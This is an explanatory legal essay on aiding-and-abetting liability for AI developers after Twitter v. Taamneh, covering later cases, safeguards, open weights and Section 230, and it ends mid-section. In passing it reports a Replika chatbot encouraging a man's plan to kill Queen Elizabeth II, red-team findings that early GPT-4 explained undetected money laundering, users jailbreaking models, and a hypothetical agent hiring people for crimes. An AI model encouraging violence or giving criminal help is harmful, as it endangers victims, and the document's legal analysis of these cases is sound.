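# Aiding-and-abetting liability for AI developers after Twitter v. Taamneh

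## What did Twitter v. Taamneh decide, and how does its test work?

Aiding and abetting is a form of secondary liability, which in US law means legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed. It applies to a person who knowingly gives substantial help to someone else's wrong. The Supreme Court's main modern account of the civil rule is *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*, decided on 18 May 2023. The defendants were social media companies and the wrong was a terrorist attack abroad, but the justices based their test on ordinary tort and criminal law. The test therefore matters to any company whose products criminals can use, including AI developers.

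### The Reina attack and the Anti-Terrorism Act

On New Year's Day 2017, a gunman, Abdulkadir Masharipov, attacked the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on behalf of the Islamic State of Iraq and Syria (ISIS). He killed 39 people and injured 79, according to the Free Speech Center's *Twitter v. Taamneh*. American relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, which owns YouTube. They alleged that the companies had for years knowingly let ISIS recruit, raise money and spread propaganda on their platforms, and had earned advertising revenue from its posts.

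The family relied on the Anti-Terrorism Act (ATA), which lets Americans injured by international terrorism sue for three times their damages. In *Reading Minds*, a 2025 note in the *Columbia Law Review*, Mentzer traces the Act to the 1985 hijacking of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro* and the murder of an American passenger. Congress passed the civil provision in 1990. A judgment against the terrorists is rarely worth much, because attackers tend to die in their attacks, live beyond the reach of US courts or own nothing a court could seize. Victims therefore sought damages from banks, donors and companies that had dealt with terrorist groups, but Congress had not said whether such helpers were liable.

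Courts disagreed about what that silence meant. In 1994 the Supreme Court had told judges not to presume aiding-and-abetting liability where a statute does not mention it. Some courts followed that rule and rejected aiding-and-abetting claims under the ATA, while others found reasons not to apply it. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, avoided the problem by treating material support for terrorists as itself an act of international terrorism, which made a donor a primary wrongdoer.

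Congress settled the matter in 2016 with the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act (JASTA), which it passed over President Obama's veto. Most of the debate was about whether the families of September 11 victims could sue Saudi Arabia. JASTA also extended the ATA, however, to anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance". Its stated purpose was to give plaintiffs "the broadest possible basis" for relief that the Constitution allows. Judge Pillard (2026), in *Atchley v. AstraZeneca UK Limited*, a ruling of the federal appeals court in Washington, reduces an aiding claim under the amended Act to three elements:

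1. A US national suffered an injury arising from an act of international terrorism.
2. A designated organization, meaning a group that the US government has formally listed as a foreign terrorist organization, committed, planned or authorized that act.
3. The defendant aided and abetted the act by knowingly providing substantial assistance.

The first two elements keep the Act narrow. Mentzer summarizes international terrorism as a crime that is dangerous to human life, appears intended to intimidate civilians or influence a government, and occurs primarily outside the United States. If a lone American with no tie to a listed group shoots people in an American city, the victims have no aiding claim under the Act, though they may have claims under state tort law.

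### Halberstam and culpable participation

Congress also named *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., as the proper framework for aiding and abetting. Bernard Welch, a burglar, killed a man named Halberstam during a break-in. Linda Hamilton had lived with Welch for five years. She kept his books, did his banking and helped make the proceeds of his stolen goods look legitimate, and the couple grew rich with no other means of support. She was not at the scene and did not know about the burglary or the killing. The court still held her liable for the death because she knew Welch was committing some kind of property crime at night, and violence is a foreseeable risk of such crimes.

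The judges drew three requirements from older cases. The person whom the defendant helped must commit a wrongful act that causes an injury. The defendant must be generally aware, at the time of helping, of playing a role in some illegal activity. And the defendant must knowingly and substantially assist the wrong itself. For deciding whether assistance was substantial, they listed six considerations, the Halberstam factors:

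- the nature of the act that the defendant assisted
- the amount of assistance
- whether the defendant was present when the wrong took place
- the defendant's relation to the wrongdoer
- the defendant's state of mind
- how long the assistance lasted

This framework fits a burglar's bookkeeper better than a website with a billion users, and several justices complained about it at oral argument. Mentzer recounts that Justice Alito described a telephone company that learns a gangster is using his phone for mob business. Alito thought the company would meet the Halberstam elements, but when he asked the government's lawyer whether it would be liable, the lawyer answered, "Perhaps not. Probably not."

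Justice Thomas, writing for a unanimous Court, kept the framework but read it in light of its purpose. The official summary in Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) defines aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The six factors help a court identify such participation, but the court should not treat them as a checklist. Thomas took the emphasis on culpability from the common law, the rules judges have developed case by case. He reasoned that if liability did not require some blameworthy conduct, it would reach passive bystanders and people who deliver mail that happens to help a criminal.

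A plaintiff must show both knowledge and assistance, but a strong showing of one can make up for a weaker showing of the other. A defendant who gave direct and unusual help may therefore be liable on less evidence about its state of mind, while one who did little or nothing is liable only if the evidence of intent is strong.

The Court also decided what a defendant must have assisted. The family argued that helping ISIS was enough, while the companies argued that liability required helping the Reina attack. Thomas mostly agreed with the companies because aiding and abetting concerns specific wrongful acts, so general support for what he called a "transcendent enterprise" is not enough. But he did not require a strict link between the assistance and the attack. A helper need not know every detail of the plan, and may be liable for further wrongs that were a foreseeable risk of the intended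 one.

Pillard describes the result as a scale. When the link between the help and the attack is close, for instance because the terrorists planned the attack on the defendant's platform, a court can infer culpability more easily. As the link weakens, the plaintiff must show intentional aid that substantially furthered the attack. Without a concrete link, the plaintiff can establish liability only by showing help so pervasive and systemic that the defendant was practically in business with the group, and so assisted everything it did. Hamilton is the model for this last kind of case, since her work for Welch supported every burglary he committed.

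### Why the claim against the platforms failed

The family had satisfied the first two Halberstam requirements, because ISIS had committed a wrong and the companies knew they were playing some sort of role in its activities. The family's claim failed on the third requirement, knowing and substantial assistance.

Thomas began with what the companies had done. They had built platforms and opened them to the public, and ISIS could upload material "just like everyone else". *The "Just Like Everyone Else" Test*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, takes its title from that phrase. Thomas observed that criminals also use mobile phones and email, and that people don't ordinarily think a phone company aids a drug deal just because the dealers arranged it by phone, even if the company's conference-call feature made the sale easier.

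The family's best evidence of active help was the recommendation algorithms, which had steered some users towards ISIS videos. Thomas treated these as part of the same infrastructure. On the facts alleged, the algorithms matched content with any user likely to view it, regardless of what it was. Once the algorithms were running, the companies "at most allegedly stood back and watched". This part of the reasoning depends heavily on the pleadings, because the family had not alleged that the companies picked out ISIS material for promotion or even inspected most uploads.

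The companies also had the same relationship with ISIS as with more than a billion other users, which was "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". They had not given the group special treatment or encouragement. Their connection to the Reina attack was even more distant, because the family did not allege that ISIS had used any of the platforms to plan the attack, or that Masharipov had ever used Facebook, YouTube or Twitter.

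The remaining complaint was that the companies had not done enough to remove ISIS. Both tort and criminal law are reluctant to treat such a failure to act as aiding and abetting. Thomas wrote that the claim might have been stronger if the family had identified an independent duty to remove the content, but the family found no case that required a communications provider to cut off customers after learning of their illicit purposes. He allowed that such a duty might exist in some situations, but wrote that even then it would not have turned the companies' "distant inaction" into knowing and substantial assistance with this attack.

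Thomas also objected that if letting ISIS use a platform counted as aiding the Reina attack, it would count as aiding every ISIS attack anywhere in the world. The family separately alleged that Google had approved ISIS videos for a share of advertising revenue. That came closer to active help, but the claim failed because the family had not said how much money Google had shared, how many accounts were involved or what the videos contained.

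The Court did not rule out liability for providers of ordinary services. Thomas named some situations that might come out differently:

- A provider of routine services supplies them in an unusual way. His example was *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which a drug distributor mailed a doctor far more morphine than a normal practice could use.
- A seller provides wares so dangerous that selling them to a terrorist group could amount to aiding a foreseeable attack.
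- A platform consciously and selectively promotes a particular terrorist group's content.

Help of these kinds would be more direct and active, so a plaintiff might succeed with less proof of the defendant's state of mind. Justice Jackson joined the opinion but wrote separately to stress how narrow it was. The case had reached the Court on a motion to dismiss, a request to end a case before the parties gather evidence, and she cautioned that other cases with "different allegations and different records may lead to different conclusions" (quoted in The Christian Post's *Supreme Court sides with Twitter in ISIS terror attack case*). On the same day, the justices used *Taamneh* to dispose of a companion case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, without deciding how far Section 230, the federal provision that protects online services from liability for other people's content, applied.

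Commentators disagreed about the Court's reasoning. The post on The Volokh Conspiracy agreed with the Court's narrower reading of JASTA, but conceded that the wording could support a broader one, since the provider of an off-the-shelf service may know that it is helping a criminal along with everyone else. A commentary in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, argued that the justices had replaced the standard Congress chose with a new one that would add only limited clarity, and that this change may have been for Congress to make. The objection has some force, because Congress said it wanted the broadest possible basis for relief, while the Court read the statute in light of a tradition focused mainly on keeping liability narrow.

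### How much must the helper know?

Mentzer complains more specifically that JASTA requires the defendant to act "knowingly", yet the *Taamneh* opinion draws on precedents that set three different standards for the helper's state of mind.

The least demanding standard is pure knowledge, which requires the helper to be aware that the wrong is practically certain to follow. The most demanding is true purpose, which Mentzer traces to Judge Learned Hand's opinion in a 1938 counterfeiting case. Under Hand's formula, the helper must take part in the crime as something "that he wishes to bring about". Intent to facilitate falls between the two, and requires the helper to mean to make the crime easier but not to care whether it succeeds. Passages in *Taamneh* support all three. Thomas quoted the statute's "knowingly", repeated Hand's formula, and counted against the family "the lack of any defendant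 intending to assist ISIS".

Mentzer illustrates the difference with an invented case. A telecommunications company sells devices to a firm owned by Iran's Revolutionary Guard, a designated organization, after the Guard mentions that some of them are for a "foreign disruption". The disruption turns out to be a terrorist attack. Under a knowledge standard, the company is probably liable, even if it treated the Guard like any other paying customer. Under a purpose standard, the plaintiffs must prove that the company wanted the attack to happen. Under the middle standard, they must show that the company was more than indifferent to how the Guard would use the devices.

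Trial judges initially disagreed about how to apply *Taamneh*. One thought that it had changed nothing and that any help beyond the innocent or inadvertent was knowing. Another looked for specific intent. A third weighed the amount of help against the state of mind and inferred culpability from assistance that was "direct and extraordinary". Mentzer would build on the third approach by varying the required mental state, so that knowledge would suffice where the help was great but purpose would be required where it was slight. This goes further than the Court did, because Thomas let strong evidence on one side compensate for weak evidence on the other but did not say that the required mental state changes from case to case. Mentzer concedes that it would be somewhat unclear where the standard shifts.

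### The test in later cases

The Supreme Court applied the test outside terrorism in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached its drug cartels. A federal statute shields gun makers from many such suits, so Mexico invoked an exception, arguing that the companies had aided and abetted dealers who sold guns unlawfully to traffickers. On 5 June 2025 the Court unanimously rejected that claim, so the statute barred the suit, according to SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. According to the law firm Weil's summary, *Supreme Court Rejects Mexico's Effort to Hold American Gun Manufacturers Liable* (2025), Justice Kagan wrote that a merchant is not liable for criminal misuse merely because it knows that "in some fraction of cases misuse will occur", but only if it takes steps to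 promote the crime.

As Pillard recounts, Kagan also illustrated such steps with the morphine distributor in *Direct Sales*, which had "actively stimulated" the doctor's purchases, given him special discounts on his largest orders and carried on despite warnings from law enforcement. The gun case limits one of the grounds for liability that *Taamneh* left open. Guns are dangerous, yet their makers escaped liability for what independent dealers did with them. A product's danger seems to add little to the case for liability unless the seller also dealt culpably with the wrongdoer.

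*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* went further, though in copyright law, which has its own rules on secondary liability. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices of piracy by its subscribers. Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026) reports their argument that Cox kept repeat infringers online to preserve revenue while cutting off customers who didn't pay. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled for Cox on 25 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes the Court's holding that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". The copyright owner can prove that intent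 in two ways, by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that it sold a service tailored to it.

All nine justices agreed on the outcome in *Cox*, but only seven agreed on the rule. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, would have kept other forms of secondary liability available, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), a summary by an association of intellectual property lawyers. The Court sent the case back for further proceedings. *Cox* does not change the test for terrorism or ordinary tort claims, where knowledge combined with strong assistance can still be enough for liability. But it shows that a majority of the current Court is willing to infer little from a provider's decision to keep serving customers after repeated warnings about them.

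In suits under the ATA itself, banks have benefited most. Americans injured in attacks in Afghanistan between 2011 and 2016, and the families of others killed, sued Deutsche Bank, Standard Chartered and Danske Bank for serving customers allegedly linked to al-Qaeda, the Taliban and the Haqqani network. On 21 July 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the dismissal of their claims in *Ashley v. Deutsche Bank Aktiengesellschaft* (2025). In the judges' view, the banks may have been indifferent or negligent, "but indifference is not enough" (quoted in JURIST's *US federal court upholds dismissal of terror victims' claims against global banks*, 2025). Chambers' *Aiding and Abetting Under JASTA After Twitter* interprets the ruling as protecting normal banking even where a bank knows that its services ultimately serve improper purposes. On 6 March 2026 a New York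 trial court followed *Ashley* in rejecting aiding claims against the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and its founder, according to Freshfields' *Another Court Rejects ATA Claims After the Second Circuit's Decision*.

*Atchley* had the opposite outcome. The plaintiffs are American victims of Jaysh al-Mahdi, a militia that fought US forces in Iraq, and their families. They allege that drug and medical equipment companies bribed Iraq's Ministry of Health for contracts while the militia controlled it. The alleged bribes were cash, typically 20 per cent of the contract price, and free drugs that fighters could resell. The plaintiffs say Pfizer provided $3.7 million worth of a haemophilia medicine off the books in one 2006 transaction. The militia's flag flew at the ministry's entrance, and news reports described how the militia used the proceeds. The Washington appeals court had allowed the suit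 in 2022, but the Supreme Court set that ruling aside and told the appeals court to reconsider the case in light of *Taamneh*.

The court reached the same result the second time. The companies argued that the plaintiffs had to trace a particular bribe to a particular attack. Pillard answered that money is fungible and that the Supreme Court had declined in *Taamneh* to require such a strict link. She found the link sufficient because the payments went to the militia in the same years and largely in the same city as a defined set of its attacks. Because that link was indirect, she looked for stronger evidence of culpability and found it in the scale, duration and illegality of the payments.

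She also addressed Mentzer's puzzle, concluding that a plaintiff must at least allege that the defendant knew its help would be used for further acts of terrorism or would make them materially more likely. Knowing that the help went to a terrorist organization is not enough, but the plaintiff need not show that the defendant wanted the attacks. Pillard added that a "conscious intent" may be necessary where a defendant's only contribution was silence and inaction.

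The facts largely reconcile *Atchley* with *Ashley*, since secret bribes to an armed group are very different from routine banking. The appeals court revived the aiding claims in *Atchley* on 23 January 2026 and returned the case to the trial court, where the plaintiffs must still prove their allegations.

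## Could the developer of a general-purpose model meet the test?

A general-purpose model is an AI model offered to the public for a wide range of lawful uses. Its developer resembles the companies that won in *Taamneh* in some respects. The developer offers the same service to everyone, most customers use that service lawfully, and the developer rarely knows that a particular user is planning a crime.

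### The same service for everyone

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico alleged that gun manufacturers knew which dealers sold to traffickers and supplied those dealers anyway. Justice Kagan thought it "far from clear" that this alone could ever be aiding and abetting, since the manufacturers treated rogue dealers the same as honest ones. She did not have to decide the point, because Mexico had not named the dealers or shown that the manufacturers could identify them. Mexico also complained that criminals could remove the guns' serial numbers. Kagan answered that a manufacturer does not join in a crime by failing to make a design improvement that the law does not require. A victim who argues that a developer should have trained its model to refuse more requests can expect a similar answer.

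Criminal prosecutions suggest the same conclusion. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on criminal liability and generative AI, contrasts the cases against Backpage and FedEx. A jury convicted three executives of Backpage, a classified advertising site whose staff rewrote prostitution ads to disguise what they offered and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. A 2014 indictment accused FedEx of shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated government warnings, but prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. The guide attributes the different outcomes to how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company had built its business around them. By those measures, the developer of a general-purpose model is much closer to FedEx than to Backpage. The comparison is only suggestive, since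 prosecutors never explained why they dropped the FedEx case and the Backpage convictions rested on a different statute.

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, are also sceptical about liability. They imagine a user who asks a model for a manual on contract killing, follows it and kills someone. A court might hold a human author liable for writing such a manual with the purpose of helping killers. But they argue that proving the required mental state against an AI developer is "nearly impossible at the scale of modern systems". Nobody at the company decides how the model will respond to a given prompt, and general knowledge that it sometimes gives dangerous advice is probably not enough. They expect exceptions to be rare. One might be a company that made its model better at assisting crimes by telling employees who rate its answers to reward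 helpfulness whatever the request.

That argument dates from 2023 and focuses on how companies design and train models. Large developers now also scan conversations for misuse, and employees review some of the accounts that the software flags. The lawsuits over the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, concern one such account. Scale still makes it very hard to prove that a developer knew about a user nobody had noticed. But once an employee has read a named customer's conversations, the company's own records may show what it knew. Henderson and colleagues acknowledged that a company aware of specific incidents connected to a crime might have the necessary mental state.

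### An answer written for one person

The case for liability starts from the fact that a model composes a new answer to one person's request, whereas Twitter carried messages that ISIS had written. The developer also influences that answer by training the model to help with some requests and refuse others. This makes it harder to say that the developer "stood back and watched" while someone else used its infrastructure. Few people would call a human consultant passive if the consultant had written the same advice for a terrorist.

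The developer can reply that it gives every user tailored answers, so a terrorist who gets one has received no special treatment. This reply is strong on the company's relationship with the user but weaker on the amount of help, since a detailed answer to a question about an attack is more direct assistance than a place to post videos. Under *Taamneh*, a plaintiff who shows more direct help needs less evidence of knowledge, but must still prove knowledge.

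*Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, in a federal trial court in California, shows how a judge might use these differences. The plaintiffs lost money in a scheme to inflate the price of a Chinese penny stock. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's advertising tools, one of which writes and alters ads with generative AI, to produce at least 86 versions of ads featuring a well-known market analyst. On 24 March 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg let their claim for aiding and abetting fraud proceed. He applied California's common-law rule, which requires that the defendant knew of the other person's wrong and substantially assisted it.

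Seeborg accepted that general knowledge of illegal activity on a platform does not prove knowledge of the conduct that injured the plaintiff, according to *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), on Tushnet's blog. But extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) show that he saw two ways Meta might have known about this fraud. First, Meta's review process had approved ads so absurd that a jury could infer the company recognized them as fraudulent. Second, Meta might have learned of the fraud earlier, when a scammer asked its tool for an ad with a celebrity, a secret chat room and "the promise of unfathomable riches".

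Seeborg dismissed the suit on 11 June 2026, before any jury heard the evidence, because a federal securities statute barred the state-law claims, according to *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. On 17 July another judge of the same court held that two similar suits were barred for the same reason. The March ruling therefore illustrates a possible argument but carries little weight as authority.

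### Can a company know what its model processes?

Meta had argued that it did not know what the ads contained because software did most of the reviewing. Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use the software and so could not claim ignorance. Eric Goldman's blog criticizes this as a superficial treatment of the hard question of when a machine "knows" something. Seeborg may instead have been treating automated review as willful blindness, a deliberate effort to avoid learning the truth. The blog objects that he did not justify that either, even though companies now routinely leave screening to machines.

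Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an AI system cannot have a guilty mind, because the law treats it as software without personhood. Krook imagines an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, hiring people online to perform the physical parts of a crime. Those people may not realize what they are doing, and the user may have asked for something lawful. Krook calls the result a responsibility gap, since a crime has occurred but perhaps nobody involved had the necessary intent.

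Krook also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot on the Replika app in 2021 that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot encouraged him, and police later arrested him carrying a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle. Krook argues that a human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory under English law, where even slight encouragement can be enough. For developers, Krook proposes new offences, including strict liability, which requires no proof of a guilty mind, for public harm and systemic risks. These proposed reforms do not show that a US court could find a developer liable under *Taamneh*.

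Since a 1909 railroad case, American courts have held corporations criminally liable for what employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. Just Security expects pressure to extend this rule as AI agents take over employees' work. California's AB 316 already stops a company from escaping liability merely by arguing that its AI acted autonomously, according to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026). The plaintiff must still prove the elements of the claim, including knowledge in an aiding case.

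An employee's knowledge is the firmest basis for saying that the company knew. An automated flag that nobody read is weaker, though it may show that the company had the information and chose not to look. The model's processing of a prompt is the weakest. If processing counted as the company's knowledge, the developer would "know" everything that every user typed, and the knowledge requirement would exclude almost nobody. *Taamneh* weighs against that result, because the platforms' algorithms in that case also processed ISIS material, and the companies did not have a culpable state of mind as a result.

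### Safeguards, circumvention and test results

Safeguards generally help a developer, even when they fail. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), Justice Thomas counted Cox's warnings, suspensions and terminations as evidence that it had discouraged piracy, although it had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement over about two years. In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement*, the law professor Ronald Mann expects lawyers to use the decision in disputes about AI that strays without anyone intending it. Although *Cox* is a copyright case, a developer could similarly argue under *Taamneh* that its efforts to prevent a crime are evidence that it did not consciously participate in it.

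The developer's defense is stronger still if the user circumvented the safeguards, or "jailbroke" the model. Henderson and colleagues argue that the more work a user does to obtain a harmful answer, the more sense it makes to hold the user responsible rather than the developer. A court might even treat the user's conduct as a superseding cause, an intervening act that breaks the legal connection between the developer and the harm. This defense would be much weaker if the developer had loosened its safeguards to attract criminals or had taught users how to evade them.

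Test results are a bigger problem for developers because they prove that a company knew what its model could do. Before releasing a model, developers hire people to provoke harmful answers, a practice called red teaming. OpenAI's testers found, for instance, that early versions of GPT-4 would readily explain how to launder money without detection. Correcting such a problem creates more evidence that the company knew about it. But this is general knowledge of possible misuse, since a red-team report about money laundering does not identify any launderer. In *Cox*, Justice Sotomayor wrote separately that a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge, but only if the knowledge is specific enough.

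The same report could matter more in a prosecution for recklessness, where prosecutors accuse the company of its own crime rather than of helping with a user's. Just Security describes the conviction of a California dog owner whose animals killed a neighbour after about 30 earlier incidents and many warnings. The guide suggests that a developer might face charges if it received repeated, credible reports of specific and imminent harm and still rejected feasible safeguards. It rates the present risk as low, and notes that a jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the Pinto's fuel tank.

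### Three hypothetical cases under the ATA

Suppose that a designated organization plans and carries out an attack abroad that injures an American, and that someone working for it prepared with the help of an American company's model, whose answers were of real use. The plaintiff can then meet the first two elements of an ATA aiding claim, but must still show that the developer's assistance was knowing and substantial. Two of the six Halberstam factors hardly change from case to case, since the act is grave and the developer is absent from the scene. The other four vary with the facts.

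| Factor | Unflagged member | Member whom staff reviewed and let continue | Service customized for a known front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of assistance | Ordinary answers | Ordinary answers, some of them after the review | Features or support built for the group |
| Relation to the wrongdoer | Same as any customer | Same terms, but staff know of this user | Individual dealings with the group |
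| State of mind | No awareness of the user | Depends on what staff learned | Knows who the customer is and perhaps its plans |
| Duration | The life of the account | Chiefly the period after the review | The life of the arrangement |

If a member of a terrorist group pays for an ordinary account and nothing draws the developer's attention to it, the claim fails for lack of knowledge. The model may have given more direct help than Twitter gave ISIS, but the developer did not know about the member or the coming attack. Evidence that terrorists in general use chatbots would not change the result.

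If the company's staff reviewed the account of a user who belonged to a terrorist organization, the outcome depends on what the reviewers learned. Under Judge Pillard's approach in *Atchley*, they must have learned that the model's help would serve further terrorism or make it materially more likely, and not merely that the user was a member. Answers the model gave before the review add little to the claim, because the company did not yet know whom it was helping.

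If the reviewers saw preparations for an attack and left the account open, the plaintiff has a serious argument. The company would say that it only failed to cut off a customer, and *Taamneh* and the gun case both support that defence. The plaintiff would reply that the model kept producing new help after the company knew what the help was for. In *Cox*, Justice Sotomayor reasoned that a person who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone, may be liable without wanting the shooting. But only Justice Jackson joined her opinion, and real reviewers will seldom be certain. A claim might survive a motion to dismiss if there is clear evidence of an attack plan, but it should not if staff honestly mistook the plan for fiction.

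**A service customized for a known front.** Here the customer is a company that the developer knows is acting for the organization, and the developer adapts its model to the group's needs. The nature of the assistance decides this case, because the developer can no longer argue that it treated the group like any other customer. Its conduct resembles that of the morphine distributor in *Direct Sales*, and a court could infer culpable participation from it. The claim would be very strong if the developer adapted the model to help plan attacks, but weaker if it built the front a payroll assistant. In the payroll case, the plaintiff would have to show that the developer knew its work also supported terrorism.

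### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately, and the developer has no account to review, sees no conversations and cannot withdraw the copy. The second hypothetical case therefore cannot arise in the same form, and most claims would fail for lack of knowledge, as in the first case.

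The gun manufacturers were in a comparable position. They sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and the U.S. Supreme Court saw no reason to believe that the manufacturers kept track of what individual dealers did. Prosecutors have also signalled restraint towards people who publish code. Just Security reports that in August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". Galeotti was speaking about digital assets, and a statement of enforcement policy does not bind a court in a civil suit.

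A developer could still be liable if it built or promoted a downloadable model for a terrorist group, but a more likely defendant is someone who later retrains the model or runs it for others. Henderson and colleagues suggest that a third party who retrains a model for an explicitly harmful purpose might meet the test, if that purpose is proved. A company that runs the downloaded model for its own customers can monitor them, and so may gain knowledge that the original developer lacks.

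### Why most lone attackers fall outside the Act

All three hypothetical cases assume that a designated organization committed, planned or authorized the attack. That assumption usually fails when an attacker acts alone, even if he admires such a group. *How Civil Aiding and Abetting Liability for Terrorist Activities Applies* (Parr 2024), a student comment on social media companies, describes how terrorist organizations recruit online in stages, from a general pitch to a wide audience to practical instructions and sometimes a choice of target. If the group supplied the instructions and the target, a plaintiff can argue that it planned or authorized the attack. If the attacker only watched its propaganda and then turned to a chatbot, the group may have inspired the attack without planning or authorizing it. The chatbot's help does not satisfy the Act's requirement, which concerns what the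 organization did.

That leaves most victims of lone attackers with state tort law. State aiding-and-abetting rules such as California's cover a much wider range of wrongs but still require knowledge.

### Does the test reward companies for not looking?

If reviewing an account can create knowledge, a developer can reduce its legal risk by reviewing fewer accounts. Tushnet's blog calls this the moderator's dilemma. Henderson and colleagues point out that training presents a similar problem, because correcting harmful answers makes a model safer but also creates evidence that the company knew about the danger. Sotomayor complained in *Cox* that the majority had left internet providers free to sell connections to known pirates "without lifting a finger to prevent infringement". Mexico had earlier raised the same objection, accusing gun manufacturers of a "see-no-evil, hear-no-evil, speak-no-evil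 approach", and the Court still treated their failure to monitor dealers as inaction.

A plaintiff who cannot prove actual knowledge might argue willful blindness. Under a 2011 Supreme Court patent decision, a defendant is willfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The doctrine could reach a manager who tells staff not to open a file that probably concerns an attack. It is less likely to reach a developer that never set up a review system, because that developer has no particular suspicion to confirm.

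Defenders of the knowledge standard can also say that reviewing accounts creates legal risk only for a company that ignores what it finds. A developer that reviews an account and closes it has stopped helping, and *Cox* suggests that its efforts will count in its favour. This is a good reply for clear cases, but it is less reassuring for a developer with many ambiguous ones, because its reviewers will sometimes leave open an account they should have closed, and their notes will become evidence.

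In *Bouck*, Seeborg found possible knowledge in Meta's review of the ads, which gives companies a reason to review less. He tried to limit this effect by saying that routine review would often not amount to knowledge and that these ads were unusually blatant. His alternative theory, that Meta learned of the fraud from the scammer's prompt, would remove the incentive to review less, but it raises the difficulties of treating information given to a machine as the company's knowledge.

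Legislatures can require precautions directly. According to Yao, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety frameworks, manage risks and report critical incidents. Such duties apply whether or not a company knew about a particular user.

### How negligence differs

In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, but need not prove that the defendant knew about the crime. A test report showing a serious risk of misuse can help prove that the harm was foreseeable, while good safeguards help show that the developer was careful. A developer that reviews no accounts may have to explain why a reasonable company would not have reviewed them either. A jailbreak is a weaker defence than it would be against an aiding-and-abetting claim, because the plaintiff can argue that reasonable precautions would have stopped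 it, as Henderson and colleagues note.

The plaintiff faces other obstacles. Tort law does not usually require one person to protect another from a third party's crime unless they have a special relationship. In *Bouck*, Seeborg let the negligence claim proceed without such a relationship because the plaintiffs had alleged that Meta did more than fail to act. He also declined to apply the rule against recovering purely financial losses in negligence, a decision that The Volokh Conspiracy criticized as mistaken. That rule would not block a claim by someone whom an attacker had physically injured.

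Causation may be harder to establish. Yao observes that a developer cannot predict exactly what its model will produce or which steps an agent will take. Some scholars answer that harm of a general type is foreseeable even when the details are not. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty of care but doubts that it is enough to divide the blame between developer and user. Yao proposes using logs of the interaction to find where an agent departed from what its user had authorized. Developers would be expected to build agents that check their instructions and keep such logs. The proposal is less useful when the agent does exactly what a criminal asked, because there is no departure to find.

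Negligence and aiding can also overlap. Yao explains that the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American common law, recognizes liability for someone who substantially assists a harmful result while breaching a separate duty of their own. A plaintiff who showed that a developer owed such a duty might therefore not have to prove that the developer knew about the user's crime. However, the claim would arise under state law and would not bring the triple damages available under the ATA.

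## Does Section 230 or the First Amendment protect the developer?

A developer accused of aiding a crime may have two defences besides arguing that it did not knowingly help. Section 230, part of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content that someone else provided. The First Amendment limits the liability that courts can impose for speech. Judges developed both bodies of law in cases about material people had written, and they are still working out how either applies to text generated by a model.

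### What Section 230 requires

Section 230 immunity has three conditions. The defendant must provide or use an "interactive computer service", a term that covers websites, internet providers and most other online services. The claim must treat the defendant as the "publisher or speaker" of some information. That information must come from "another information content provider", meaning someone other than the defendant.

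A company that runs a chatbot online probably meets the first condition. The statutory definition includes suppliers of software that picks, chooses, analyses or digests content, if they give multiple users access to a server. A developer that only publishes its model's weights gives nobody access to a server, so it is less certain to meet the condition.

The second condition excludes claims about conduct other than publishing. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), three young men died in a high-speed car crash, and parents blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let the suit proceed because the parents challenged the product's design, not anything a user had posted.

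Most of the argument about AI concerns the third condition. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Several people can be responsible for the same content, so a service can lose its protection by helping to create something that a user began.

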